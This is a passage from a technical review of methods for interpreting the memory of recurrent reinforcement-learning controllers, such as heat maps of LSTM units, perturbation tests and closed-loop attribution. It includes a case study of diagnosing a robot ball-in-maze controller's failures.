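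Sorting the rows by activation showed that fewer than 50 were strongly coloured throughout an episode. The others were grey or coloured for only two to eight steps at a time. Some of the top rows were coloured when a health pack was in view and grey otherwise, which suggested that these units represented health packs. In one instance, they stayed grey for five steps while a pack was in view. A saliency map of the image did not highlight the pack either, so the analyst guessed that the network had not yet detected it.

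Two other rows changed colour with the agent's turns. One was blue for left turns and orange for right, and the other was the reverse. Both were strongly coloured when the agent turned away from three nearby packs to fetch others outside its view. The analyst suggested that the agent was heading for packs it had seen earlier.

The analyst also examined an episode in which the agent died from poison. One row changed from light orange to blue when the agent picked up a vial, then drifted back through grey to orange. The analyst interpreted this unit as a record of the agent's health, which the agent never receives as an input. But the row did not turn blue at the second-to-last vial. The analyst thought the agent had tried to dodge that vial, lost sight of it and treated it as avoided.

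The row could instead be a fading trace of the last vial that the network registered, a simpler description that fits about as well. If the row recorded health, it should also rise with each health pack and fall between packs, so checking it at those moments would help tell the two descriptions apart.

### Three experts

Jaunet and colleagues then gave the tool to three researchers who build such agents. After a ten-minute demonstration, each spent 35 minutes using it to examine the same new agent, which had a 128-unit GRU. The agent had to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and died if it got the order wrong.

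The first expert found two units that turned blue around the time the agent collected the health pack and stayed blue until the end. He described them as flags recording that the agent had the pack and should look for the sphere. But they had switched on four steps before the agent reached the pack, so they might instead have recorded that it was about to reach it. The second expert found a unit that seemed to record whether the agent had seen the health pack.

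Each of the third expert's labels fitted the episodes he had looked at so far, but his work shows how easily a label can fail on a new one. He found a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards, and concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, the same unit started out grey because no armour was in view, whereas the first episode had begun with the red armour in view. He changed the label to "has seen an armour", then added that the unit also recorded whether the agent had collected the green one.

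All three experts concluded that the agent worked on one item at a time and stored which items it had collected, not where it had seen the others. Two called the tool easy to use, while the third felt overwhelmed at first. All three rated the plot of similar memory states as the most useful view and found it hard to zoom in on particular rows of the heat map. They were judging how useful the tool was, not whether the labels were right. The first expert had designed the agent and helped design the tool, so he was not a neutral judge. In a revised version of the paper, Jaunet and colleagues say that the tool can neither confirm nor refute such findings, and that they are hints for hypotheses to test by other means.

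They ran one such test themselves, on the health-pack agent. They set some of the 512 units to zero before each decision and averaged the results over 100 episodes.

| Units kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 504.0 | 37.6 | 4.3 |
| The 256 most active | 493.9 | 37.9 | 4.7 |
| 12 chosen by analysts | 462.3 | 34.4 | 4.9 |

Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least 256 units are not essential. That may be true, but the test had no run with the 256 least active units or with 256 chosen at random, so it doesn't show that bright units matter more than dim ones. If the network stores the same information in many places, any half of the units might be enough. The result for the 12 units is striking because the agent still survived 92% as long, although it ran in circles and bumped into walls. But it is weak evidence about memory in particular, because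 the current image reaches the action layer only through the GRU, and those 12 units therefore carried what the agent was seeing as well as what it had stored.

### Activation and use

In the revised paper, Jaunet and colleagues defend the use of activations by arguing that modern training methods, such as a penalty on large weights, make it highly improbable that a feature the network doesn't use will have a high activation. This expectation is reasonable for a whole network over many episodes, but much less so for a single unit at a single step. In the worked example, the cell is brightest at step 1, nineteen steps before its content has much effect on the action.

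Even a value that reaches the action layer may make no difference to the choice. The layer computes a score for each action $a$,

$$u_a = b_a + \sum_i w_{a,i}\,h_i,$$

and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. A unit at 0.9 with the same weight for every action raises all the scores equally and changes nothing. A unit that stays near 1 for the whole episode would top the list when the rows are sorted by activation, but because it never changes, it can't explain why the agent turned left at one step and right at another. Some heat maps avoid this by weighting each activation by its effect on the action.

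The opposite error is to overlook dim rows. Suppose a network stores a fact by shifting 100 units by 0.05 each, and the action layer gives each a weight of 0.2. The shift moves the score by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1$, but on the heat map it is a barely visible change of shade in 100 scattered rows. A unit that jumps from 0 to 0.9 is easy to see, yet with the same weight it moves the score by only 0.18.

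A row that matches an event may also be a by-product. A unit that is active whenever a health pack is in view could be steering the agent towards the pack, or it could be responding to the pack's colour while other units steer. Searching through many rows adds the risk of coincidence. If 512 rows varied independently and followed a bell curve, the most unusual one in any interval would typically lie about three standard deviations from the average, even if nothing unusual had happened in the game. Sorting by "similar" puts that row at the top. Choosing a row in one episode and checking it in others, as the third expert did, guards against coincidence but not against by-products.

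More systematic labelling has the same limit. *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that forecast air pollution in Hong Kong. Shen and colleagues compare the distribution of each unit's values across ranges of a feature, such as wind speed, and group units that respond alike. They prefer this to changing the features because the features are correlated. But if two pollutants rise and fall together, a unit that responds to one will also seem to respond to the other. They compute gradients separately to find which features affect the forecast. For robot controllers, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses decision trees to find the factors behind the behaviour of compact networks, aiming to measure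 interpretability instead of judging it by eye.

### The step response of a single unit

Control engineers often test an unfamiliar system by suddenly changing its input and watching how the output settles. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, applied this test to LSTMs. They took each unit out of a trained network, with its input and recurrent weights, and fed it two signals, first a jump from 0 to 1 and then a sine wave. They meant the size of the response to indicate how much the unit contributes to the output, and the settling time to indicate whether the unit is fast or slow.

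Hasani and colleagues had robots and self-driving cars in mind, but none of their four tasks involved control. The LSTMs recognised handwritten digits, forecast stock prices and carbon dioxide levels, and classified protein structure. The digit network had 64 units and read each image pixel by pixel over 784 steps. When the researchers sorted its memory heat map by settling time, the fast units at the top reacted to a pen stroke almost at once, and the slower ones below reacted later. With this sorting, the order of the rows means the same thing in every episode.

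To test whether units with strong responses were important, Hasani and colleagues removed units one at a time from networks with 128 units. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, removing units with large responses did more damage. In the protein network, the error was about the same whichever unit they removed. They count this as a success too, because the responses had predicted equal contributions, but their own figures make that doubtful. The change in output after the jump had a spread of 0.54 across the protein network's units, nearly as much as the 0.58 in the digit network, where removal had very unequal effects. The spread in the carbon dioxide network was only 0.12. Removing one unit at a time also misses the importance of units that can stand in for each other, as occlusion does with two sensors that measure the same speed.

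When the researchers trained larger networks on the same data, each unit's response to the sine wave shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. A memory heat map may therefore have paler rows for a large network than for a small one trained on the same task.

Testing a unit in isolation leaves out the other units, which also affect its gates in the full network. The test can mislead even without that complication. In the worked example, suppose the cue jumps to 1 and stays there while the trigger remains at 0. The hidden state reaches 96% of its final value at the second step because the tanh saturates, but that final value is only 0.02 because the output gate is nearly closed. The test would classify the unit as fast and weak, even though its cell takes more than 13 steps to lose half of its content and the unit determines every action the controller takes.

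### Shrinking the memory by one percent

Disturbing a controller's memory and measuring the change in its action shows more directly when the controller uses that memory. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, with agents that had a 256-unit LSTM. They mostly studied the current image, blurring one small patch at a time and measuring the change in the action scores $u$ as half the squared distance between the scores before and after the blur.

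A result from Pong shows why a heat map of the image alone is not enough to explain an LSTM controller. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent needs to give them little attention in each frame. However, they blurred only the current frame, so the LSTM still had information from earlier frames. The map may have left out the ball because the agent was relying on its memory of where the ball had been.

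To measure the role of memory, they reduced the whole cell state $c$ by 1% and applied the same formula:

$$M_t=\tfrac12\big\|u(c)-u(0.99\,c)\big\|^2\approx\tfrac12\,(0.01)^2\,\Big\|\sum_i c_i\frac{\partial u}{\partial c_i}\Big\|^2$$

As the approximation on the right shows, this is close to gradient × input, summed over all units and squared. It gives one number per step, so the heat map has a single row. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball hit the paddle. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear.

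In the worked example, the method reveals a difference that the activation row doesn't show. The cell state is almost the same at steps 19 and 20, but shrinking it by 1% changes the action by less than 0.0001 at step 19 and by 0.0032 at step 20. However, like gradients, the method handles saturated units poorly. The effects of different units can also cancel in the sum, and a single number can't show which units mattered. Causal tests that change chosen parts of the memory can address that question.

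Greydanus and colleagues call their result preliminary and caution that, just before contact, the agent may be most sensitive to any disturbance, not only to one in its memory. A small change in the paddle's movement matters a great deal at that moment and very little while the ball is far away. One way to check would be to shrink the vector of image features by 1% as well and compare the two curves. If both peaked just before contact, the peak would reflect the agent's general sensitivity at that moment. If only the memory curve peaked, that would be much better evidence that the agent was relying on what it had stored.

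## A robot that tilts a maze: heat maps used to diagnose failures

In 2018, engineers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories had an LSTM controller that solved a ball-in-maze puzzle in simulation but needed hours of further training on a real robot arm. Over the next two years, they and their colleagues tried to find out why by studying heat maps of the controller's memory. Such cases are rare; only 10 of the more than 250 papers Saulières surveyed explain policies through visual analysis.

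### The maze and the arm

The puzzle is a round board with concentric rings connected by gates. A ball starts in the outermost ring, and the robot must tilt the board so that the ball rolls through the gates to the centre. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics*, van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) mounted the board on an industrial arm with a camera above it. Every 233 milliseconds, the network receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels and chooses one of five actions. It can tilt the board by one degree in either direction around either of two axes, or keep it still.

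The first layers of the network turn the image into 256 numbers. The LSTM receives these numbers together with the previous action and reward, and a final layer turns the LSTM's hidden state into a score for each action. The controller takes the action with the highest score. As in Pong, a single image doesn't show the ball's speed, so the controller has to get it from memory.

Training the controller entirely on the arm took about 3.5 million steps, or more than nine days of continuous play. Training it first in a simulator with fixed physics reduced the training on the arm to about 220,000 steps (14 hours), although the controller still failed occasionally. When the researchers randomly varied the friction, damping, ball mass and camera delay between simulated episodes, about 55,000 steps on the arm (under four hours) were enough. Varying the colour and intensity of the light made little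 difference, which suggests that the simulator differed from the robot mainly in how the ball moved rather than how it looked.

The LSTM was an obvious place to look for the fault because it was the part of the network that dealt with movement. *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers* (Lee, van Baar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the LSTM was harder to transfer to the robot than the image layers before it. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that those image layers picked out the ball in both simulated and real images, but also that retraining only the layers after the LSTM was enough. If so, the LSTM's memory still held most of what the controller needed, and at least part of the problem was how the action layer used it.

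### Which units supply the score

Raw activations don't show how the action layer uses the memory, so Lee and colleagues multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for the chosen action. With $W_{a,j}$ for the weight from unit $j$ to action $a$, and $a_t$ for the action chosen at step $t$, the unit's contribution is

$$C_{t,j}=\frac{\max(0,\;W_{a_t,j}\,h_{t,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\;W_{a_t,k}\,h_{t,k})}.$$

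The weight is also the gradient of the action's score with respect to the unit, so this is gradient × input applied to the last layer. Saturation is not a problem here because that layer is linear.

The heat map shows a run of about 150 steps on the real arm. At each step, it colours only the largest contributors, which together supply just over half of the total, and the colour indicates the chosen action. Fewer than 10% of the 256 units are coloured at any step. Some units' rows have a single colour throughout, so those units were among the largest contributors for only one action.

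The small number of coloured units, under 10%, is weak evidence that training concentrated the decision in a few places. If the activations and weights were random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, about 7.5% of the units would supply half of the positive total, because a few of the products would be large and most would be small. If the products themselves followed a bell curve, the figure would be about 12%.

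The map also omits every unit that lowered the chosen action's score. Suppose the positive products add up to 10 and the negative ones to −8, for a score of 2. The coloured units contribute at least 5, more than twice the score, while the units that nearly prevented the action are blank. The formula also credits units that raise all the scores equally. Replacing $W_{a_t,j}$ with the winning action's weight minus the runner-up's would remove that credit.

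Lee and colleagues compared the map with the position of the ball and found units that contributed only in certain parts of the maze. Of the four examples they show, two contributed only while the ball was in a small area, and two only while it was in one particular ring. This is more informative than the number of coloured units, but it comes from a single run in which the ball moved steadily inwards, entering the second ring at step 10, the third at step 53 and the fourth at step 142. A unit that contributed only in the third ring therefore also contributed only between steps 53 and 142, so the run can't show whether it depended on the place, the time or the actions needed there.

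Scoring the match over many runs would help. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the number of situations in which a unit is active and a condition holds by the number in which at least one of the two is true. In a simulated moon lander, one unit scored 0.984 for the condition that both legs were touching the ground. A maze unit that contributed at 30 of the 89 steps in the third ring, and nowhere else, would score 0.34. Calling it a detector for the ring would be wrong, even though it contributed only there.

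### From gate to contribution

Lee and colleagues also wanted to know how far ahead the LSTM prepared an action. For each unit, they found the intervals in which a gate's value stayed above a threshold, such as 0.5, and the first step in each interval at which the unit's contribution passed a second threshold. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the interval to that step. If the output gate rises above 0.5 at step 60 and the unit's contribution passes the second threshold at step 67, the delay is 7 steps, or 1.6 seconds on the arm.

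They measured these delays for all units in 40 simulated runs with different starting positions. When the ball was about 9 pixels from the centre, some delays exceeded 20 steps, or nearly five seconds. Farther out, they were 10 steps or less. The researchers attribute this difference to the ball accelerating faster near the centre, so the controller needs more time to slow it down before a turn. They describe their results as preliminary.

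The way they measured the delay could produce much of this pattern by itself. The delay can't be negative, because the search for a contribution begins only once the gate is open, and it can't be longer than the time since the episode began. In the run on the real arm, the ball left the outer ring at step 10, so no delay in that ring could have exceeded 10 steps. If the simulated runs were similar, long delays could appear only in the inner rings, whatever the controller was doing. Starting some episodes with the ball already in an inner ring would separate the ball's position from the time elapsed.

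A unit with a steady activation may also start to contribute when the controller switches to a different tilt, because the formula uses the weights for the chosen action. In that case, the delay measures how long the gate was open before the controller next chose that action.

Even an accurate delay would not show how old the remembered information was. In the cue-and-trigger example, the output gate opens at step 20 and the cell affects the action immediately, so the delay is zero, although the cue is nineteen steps old.

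Lee and colleagues supported their explanation with a run in which they stopped passing the hidden state and cell state from one step to the next. The controller still moved the ball inwards, but when the ball was one ring from the centre, the ball took longer to get through the gate than it had in the outer rings. They concluded that the controller uses its memory in the inner ring.

This evidence is more direct, because they changed the memory instead of only observing it. But they don't give times for the same ring with and without memory, which would be the useful comparison. Times varied widely between rings even with the memory intact. In the run on the arm, the ball spent 10 steps in the first ring, 43 in the second and 89 in the third. The LSTM also still had some information about the past with its memory switched off, because it received the previous action and reward as inputs.

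### Comparing two episodes

*DynamicsExplorer*, the tool that He and colleagues built for the same controller, compares runs that failed with runs that succeeded. It first uses principal component analysis to reduce the number of rows in the heat map. The analysis replaces the 256 units with 256 uncorrelated weighted combinations of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation in the hidden state as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The heat map shows only enough components to account for more than 90% of the variation.

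The tool can also colour each row by its contribution to an action. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over all test runs, $m_j$ the direction of component $j$ and $w_a$ the vector of weights for action $a$, the contribution is

$$C_{t,j,a}=\big(m_j\cdot(h_t-\bar h)\big)\,(w_a\cdot m_j).$$

Over all components, these contributions add up to $w_a\cdot h_t-w_a\cdot\bar h$, the action's score minus the score it would have with an average hidden state, which serves as the baseline. Unlike Lee and colleagues' formula, this one keeps negative contributions.

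The reduction could discard a component that varies little but has a large effect on the action. For example, a component with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1 typically moves the score by 0.1. One with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a weight of 1 typically moves it by 0.3, but has only 9% as much variance, so it is more likely to be missing from the heat map even though it affects the action more. Each row also mixes many units, so it has no gates of its own to examine.

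Two runs seldom reach the same place at the same step, so the tool has to align them before it can compare them. It uses dynamic time warping, which can match one step in the first run to several in the second. For ball positions $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and $q_1,\dots,q_n$, it fills in a table of the lowest total distance up to each pair of steps:

$$D_{i,j}=\lVert p_i-q_j\rVert+\min(D_{i-1,j-1},\,D_{i-1,j},\,D_{i,j-1})$$

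Tracing the path with the smallest total distance back from the last entry gives the alignment. If one ball passes through positions 1, 2, 3 and a slower one through 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, the method matches equal positions and the total distance is zero. The tool then subtracts one aligned hidden state from the other and draws the result as a difference heat map. Yellow means no difference, green means a positive difference and red means a negative one.

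Aligning the runs by position lets the map compare the controller's memory at moments when the ball is in about the same place. But the ball may be moving at different speeds in the two runs, and a controller that tracks speed should then have different memories. A green or red square could therefore reflect a correct record of the speed rather than the cause of a failure. The tool can also align the runs by their hidden states, but this minimizes the differences between them and so may hide some of what the analyst is looking for.

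Once an analyst has found a suspicious pattern, the tool can search all the runs for similar ones. The search uses the same table but allows a match to begin at any step without a penalty. The analyst can search for a path the ball took, to see whether the memory is similar each time, or for a pattern in chosen components, to see whether the ball does the same thing each time.

### Stuck balls and overshooting

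*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that testing a controller with memory requires whole episodes that could really occur. These episodes also have to cover enough different situations. He and colleagues trained a controller in the simulator with a single friction setting, then tested it from 12 starting points around the outer ring, using 10 friction values at each, from zero to twice the training value. Each of the 120 episodes ended when the ball reached the centre or after 400 steps.

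The tool groups the episodes by the shape of the ball's path, without using the LSTM's memory. To compare two paths, it measures the distance from each point on one to the nearest point on the other and averages these distances in both directions. It then merges the most similar paths into clusters and shows each cluster's friction, path length, duration and speed.

The clusters showed two kinds of failure. In some runs, the ball got stuck in a ring, so its path was short and the run was long. In others, the ball overshot, rolling past a gate it should have entered. Friction tended to be higher than in training in the stuck runs and lower in the overshooting runs, as expected. But the overshooting runs also started mainly from the top right of the maze, which surprised the engineer who developed the controller, because he had expected overshooting to be independent of the starting point.

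Both kinds of failure can happen without a fault in the memory. Anand and Kothare (2026), in *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, steered a water droplet along paths on a tilting board and saw both in a conventional controller with no neural network. At a right-angled corner, that controller mostly got stuck or overshot and succeeded in only 20% of its runs, while a learned controller with a GRU memory succeeded in 95%. The physics of the task makes both mistakes easy to make, so it's impossible to tell from the path alone which part of a controller is responsible.

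He and colleagues next compared an overshooting run with a successful one from a similar starting point. In the successful run, the board tilted farther to the right from step 83 on. The overshooting run had one extra tilt action in one direction. The simulator records both the tilt and the actions, so this finding didn't require a heat map of the memory either.

To repair the controller, they trained it further with the ball always starting at the top right. They repeated the tests after 300 steps and found no more overshooting. Training with random starting points took around 10,000 more steps to fix the same problem.

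This is the most practical result of the project, and it came from the clusters, but an engineer could have chosen the same training without looking inside the network. Practising the failing start more often would also explain much of the saving. If the random starts were spread evenly over the 12 positions, one in twelve would have been at the top right, which would account for a factor of 12 in the roughly 33-fold saving.

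The repair was tested with the same starting points and friction values that had revealed the failure. He and colleagues report that the overshooting disappeared, but not what happened to the runs that had got stuck. Both the failures and the repair were in simulation. They planned to use the tool to find out why a transfer to the real arm fails, but had not yet done so.

### What the heat maps added

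The heat maps were most useful after the repair, when He and colleagues looked for what had changed in the memory. They compared two runs with the same starting point and friction, one before the extra training and one after. The difference heat map stayed almost blank until just before the first ball overshot, when several components diverged.

He and colleagues selected the components that differed most and searched the runs of both controllers for the same pattern. The six closest matches all came from the controller before the extra training, and in each the ball overshot near the same gate. They take this as confirmation that the pattern contributed to the overshooting.

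The search shows that the pattern occurred in more than one run, but not whether the pattern or the mistake came first. A ball that approaches a gate too fast produces different images from a slower one, and these images change the memory. The pattern could therefore have resulted from the ball's excess speed rather than caused the wrong tilt. It would also help to know how many overshooting runs lacked the pattern. Changing the selected components during a run and watching the ball would be a stronger test, which He and colleagues name as future work.

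They also tried to find out what individual components represented. They took four steps near a gate in which the controller repeated the same tilt, and searched for runs in which one component behaved similarly. They found the same sequence of actions with the ball in quite a different place, so that component alone did not indicate the ball's position. They then used a difference heat map of the two cases to identify two other components. When they searched for both together, they found eight stretches with the same actions and the ball in the same place.

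The contribution heat map supported this choice. Many components had large values during the four steps, but only a few added much to the score for the chosen tilt. These few included the two that the researchers had found, which makes it more likely that the controller used the two to choose the tilt. But the pair matched only one combination of position, tilt and action near one gate. He and colleagues could not find a relationship that held across the maze, and an analyst still has to find each pattern by hand.

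They also acknowledge that the tool does not examine the cell state. The difference heat map therefore can't show differences in memory while a closed output gate blocks them. The memory in the overshooting run may have differed from that in the repaired run well before the colours on the map diverged.

The only feedback on the tool came from the engineer who developed the controller. He found it very useful for identifying problem cases, choosing the extra training and checking the result. Since he already knew the system well, his opinion is weak evidence that the heat maps would help other people.

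### Later approaches to the same problem

In the same year, several members of the laboratory replaced the LSTM controller with a physics simulator that predicts the ball's motion and a program that uses these predictions to plan the tilts (Ota, Jha and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Efficient Learning for Complex and Real-Time Physical Problem Solving using Augmented Simulation*). They adjusted four friction values in the simulator to match the real maze and trained a statistical model to correct the remaining errors. The system learned to solve the maze after a few minutes on the real equipment.

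The comparison with the LSTM's hours of training is not entirely fair, because the newer system received the ball's angular position and velocity instead of raw images. The researchers also gave it the sequence of gates and a separate routine for moving the ball through each one. But friction is an explicit number in the newer system, so an engineer can measure a mismatch directly instead of looking for signs of it in the LSTM's 256 units.

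Later tools filled some of the gaps in *DynamicsExplorer*. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for Atari agents that shows the cell state as well as the hidden state. Analysts can also alter the inputs to test what a unit has stored.

*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* also examines an LSTM's cell state. The LSTM was easier to transfer to the real robot than a network without memory, since engineers had to tune one main setting by hand instead of six or more. They plotted the cell state along its main principal components, and it traced a closed, roughly elliptical path as the robot walked. The path kept its shape when they delayed the joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds. The first three components covered only 60.4% of the variation, so the plot shows the rhythm of the gait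 but leaves out much of the rest. The ease of transfer may also have little bearing on the maze, where the controller had to respond to a real ball instead of running open-loop.

Researchers have since developed the two parts of the maze project separately. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) automates the search for types of failure. Its method sorted image sequences of a simulated indoor robot's collisions into groups such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. Several of these groups matched types that people had identified by hand. Like the clusters of ball paths, they describe the circumstances of a failure but not the controller's internal workings.

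In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) compare a controller's internal activations in successful and failed runs, for robots that manipulate objects using camera images. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They link these features to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, much as He and colleagues linked components to the ball and the tilt. They then change the features' values to see how the robot's actions change, a step missing from the maze project.

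## What changes when the controller acts on its own inputs

A controller in a closed loop changes its own later inputs, whereas a classifier does not affect the recording it classifies. In the ball-in-maze puzzle, each tilt moves the ball and so changes every later camera image. A past event can influence the present action through the LSTM's memory or through the physical system, which may still be in a different state because of that event. An input heat map holds the recorded inputs fixed, so it can show a past event's influence through memory but not through the physical system.

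### A controller without memory

Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*. Suppose the plant is a machine at distance $x$ from its target, the controller's action is $u=-0.5x$, and the next distance is $x'=0.9x+u$.

| Step | Distance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

For the third action, gradient × input and occlusion with zeros both assign −0.08 to the third input and zero to the first two. This is faithful to the controller, which uses only the current distance. But the loop multiplies the distance by 0.4 at every step, so the third action is always −0.08 times the starting distance, even though the square for that first state is blank on the heat map.

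An analyst can include the plant by changing the first step and rerunning the whole loop, but has to choose between changing the machine's starting position and changing only the sensor reading. If the machine had started at its target, the third action would have been 0 instead of −0.08. If the machine had started at 1 and the sensor had wrongly read 0, the controller would have done nothing at step 1. The distance would then have been 0.9 at step 2 and 0.36 at step 3, and the third action would have been −0.18. Subtracting the new action from the original one, as in occlusion, gives the starting position a score of −0.08 and the sensor reading a score of +0.10. An engineer who wants to know the effect of a push on the machine needs the first score, and one investigating a sensor fault needs the second.

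A small total effect also doesn't mean that the controller ignored an event. The better a controller corrects a disturbance, the less that disturbance influences its later actions. Without control, 81% of the starting distance would have remained at step 3, but the controller cut this to 16%.

### Memory and previous actions

Now give the controller a memory that keeps half of its content at each step, like a cell with a forget gate of 0.5:

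$$m_t=x_t+0.5\,m_{t-1},\qquad u_t=-0.4\,m_t.$$

With the same plant and an empty memory at the start, the distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.05, and the actions are −0.4, −0.4 and −0.22. The input heat map for the third action now gives −0.10 to the first reading, −0.10 to the second and −0.02 to the third. But the two later readings were themselves consequences of the first. The total effect of a small change in the starting distance is

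$$\frac{du_T}{dx_1}=\frac{\partial u_T}{\partial x_1}+\sum_{k=2}^{T}\frac{\partial u_T}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{dx_k}{dx_1}.$$

The partial derivatives are the gradients in an ordinary heat map. The factors $dx_k/dx_1$ measure how a change in the first reading affects later readings through the loop, and calculating them requires a model of the plant. In the example, the terms are −0.10, −0.10 and −0.02, so the starting distance accounts for the entire action of −0.22.

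The sum does not fully separate the memory's influence from the plant's, because some of the influence passes through the memory and then through the plant. For example, at step 2 the stored trace of the first reading doubled the action from −0.2 to −0.4, which lowered the third reading from 0.25 to 0.05.

The engineers already have a suitable model of the wheeled loader, a larger LSTM they trained to imitate the machine. Calculating gradients through the controller and this model would give the total effect, but any errors in the imitation would carry over into the explanation.

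Some controllers also receive their previous action as an input. The maze controller did, and the loader's controller receives the size of its last change of action. The example shows what this does to a heat map, because the same controller can be written without a memory:

$$u_t=-0.4\,x_t+0.5\,u_{t-1}.$$

It takes exactly the same actions, but the heat map changes.

| Controller | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Previous action | Total effect of the start |
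|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | not an input | −0.08 |
| With memory | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 | not an input | −0.22 |
| Previous action as input | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

The last row attributes the action mainly to the previous action, which is true but not very informative. Tracing the previous action back to its own inputs divides its −0.20 equally between the first two readings, which recovers the second row. An LSTM controller that receives its previous action can carry the same information in both that input and its internal state, and training may split the information between the two in any proportion.

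Perturbation methods can also give such controllers inconsistent inputs. If an analyst changes an old reading but keeps the recorded actions, the inputs combine the new reading with actions computed from the original one. Recalculating the actions fixes this but leaves the later readings unchanged, even though different actions would have altered them.

### Following an influence through the plant

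Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate effects that pass through the plant. The analyst supplies a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The method then learns from recorded runs how each variable depends on those that point to it. It treats whatever the learned equations can't explain in a run as that run's random disturbances. It then shifts one past value slightly, keeps the disturbances the same, and calculates how much the present action changes.

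The policies in their tests acted only on the current state, so the past could influence them only through the environment. In a simplified game of blackjack, they scored the effect of earlier steps on the fourth decision by the change in that decision's predicted reward. The player's hand had about the same effect at every earlier step, because an extra point in the hand carries over to the end. Earlier decisions to draw a card had more effect the closer they were to the fourth. An input heat map would have shown no effect from any of these earlier steps.

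Another test shows how much the scores depend on the arrows in the graph. A simulated car decided when to brake using only its remaining distance. A saliency map would give the distance already travelled a score of zero, but the method gave it a peak score of 0.502, the same as the remaining distance. It scored this high because the researchers drew an arrow from distance travelled to distance remaining. If that arrow were reversed, changing the distance travelled would not change the remaining distance, and the score could drop to zero on the same data. For an LSTM controller, the graph would also need arrows into and out of the memory.

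### Compressors on a fixed schedule

A plot that follows a controller through time doesn't necessarily show how the controller's actions affect its later inputs. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* examines a controller for three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory. In a simulation based on factory data, the controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one on the day shown. The researchers computed SHAP values at each step of two trajectories that they call closed-loop. In one, they varied the demand for air and held the pressure constant, and in the other they did the reverse. The demand forecast dominated while demand was rising, and pressure mattered most while it was changing.

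These plots show how the controller's sensitivities change with the situation. But the researchers tested the controller in open loop, with inputs set in advance that its actions could not affect. In the factory, rising demand lowers the pressure unless the compressors respond, whereas in the test the pressure stayed constant whatever the controller did.

The paper calls the policy Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current state, but the network's listed architecture includes an LSTM. If the LSTM carries its memory from step to step, the controller is not memoryless. The plot then omits the memory's influence as well as the plant's, because the SHAP calculation covers only the current pressure, the forecast and the current compressor levels.

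Of the inputs, the compressor levels reflect earlier actions most directly. They generally scored low, and the paper concludes that they play a secondary role. But earlier actions also affect the pressure, which depends on how much air the compressors have supplied and how much the factory has used. Pressure scored highest in every configuration, so the compressor levels' low scores don't show that earlier actions had little influence.

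### Letting the explanation drive

An explanation can match a controller's actions closely and still fail to reproduce its behaviour when placed in the control loop. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) explain a controller by training a readable imitation of it. The imitation is a set of IF-THEN rules, such as one that gives the force to apply if a pendulum is leaning left and swinging right. When several rules apply, the imitation blends their results. They also use the rules to calculate a score for each input.

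The researchers first trained the imitation on the controller's actions near one starting state, then added samples from across the whole range of states. Finally, they ran the plant once with the original controller and once with the imitation, and trained the imitation to reduce the difference between the two runs. The table shows average errors for an inverted pendulum from 50 starting states.

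| Training of the imitation | Error in the force | Error in the angle during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range only | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Near the starting state | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Then the whole range as well | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Then whole runs | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Training the imitation near the starting state made its force about twenty times more accurate than training it on the whole range, but its run was no closer to the original. The pendulum soon left the region where the imitation was accurate. Adding samples from elsewhere made the force less accurate near the start but brought the run seven times closer to the original. An explanation checked only on inputs near one recorded moment can therefore be wrong about what the controller does next.

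The pendulum's controller had no memory, and the framework defines a controller as a mapping from the current state to an action. An LSTM controller would fit this definition only if its memory counted as part of the state, which would require an impractical number of rules. With three ranges for each input, the pendulum's two inputs need nine rules, but ten inputs would need 59,049, and LSTM controllers often have hundreds of units.

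Yin and colleagues also explained the actions of a graph neural network that controls a wheeled robot as it avoids obstacles. Across four obstacle layouts, their scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.67 with the effect of changing each feature, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP. This comparison covered individual actions, not whole runs. The scores also explain only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, so they show how sharply the robot turned but not in which direction.

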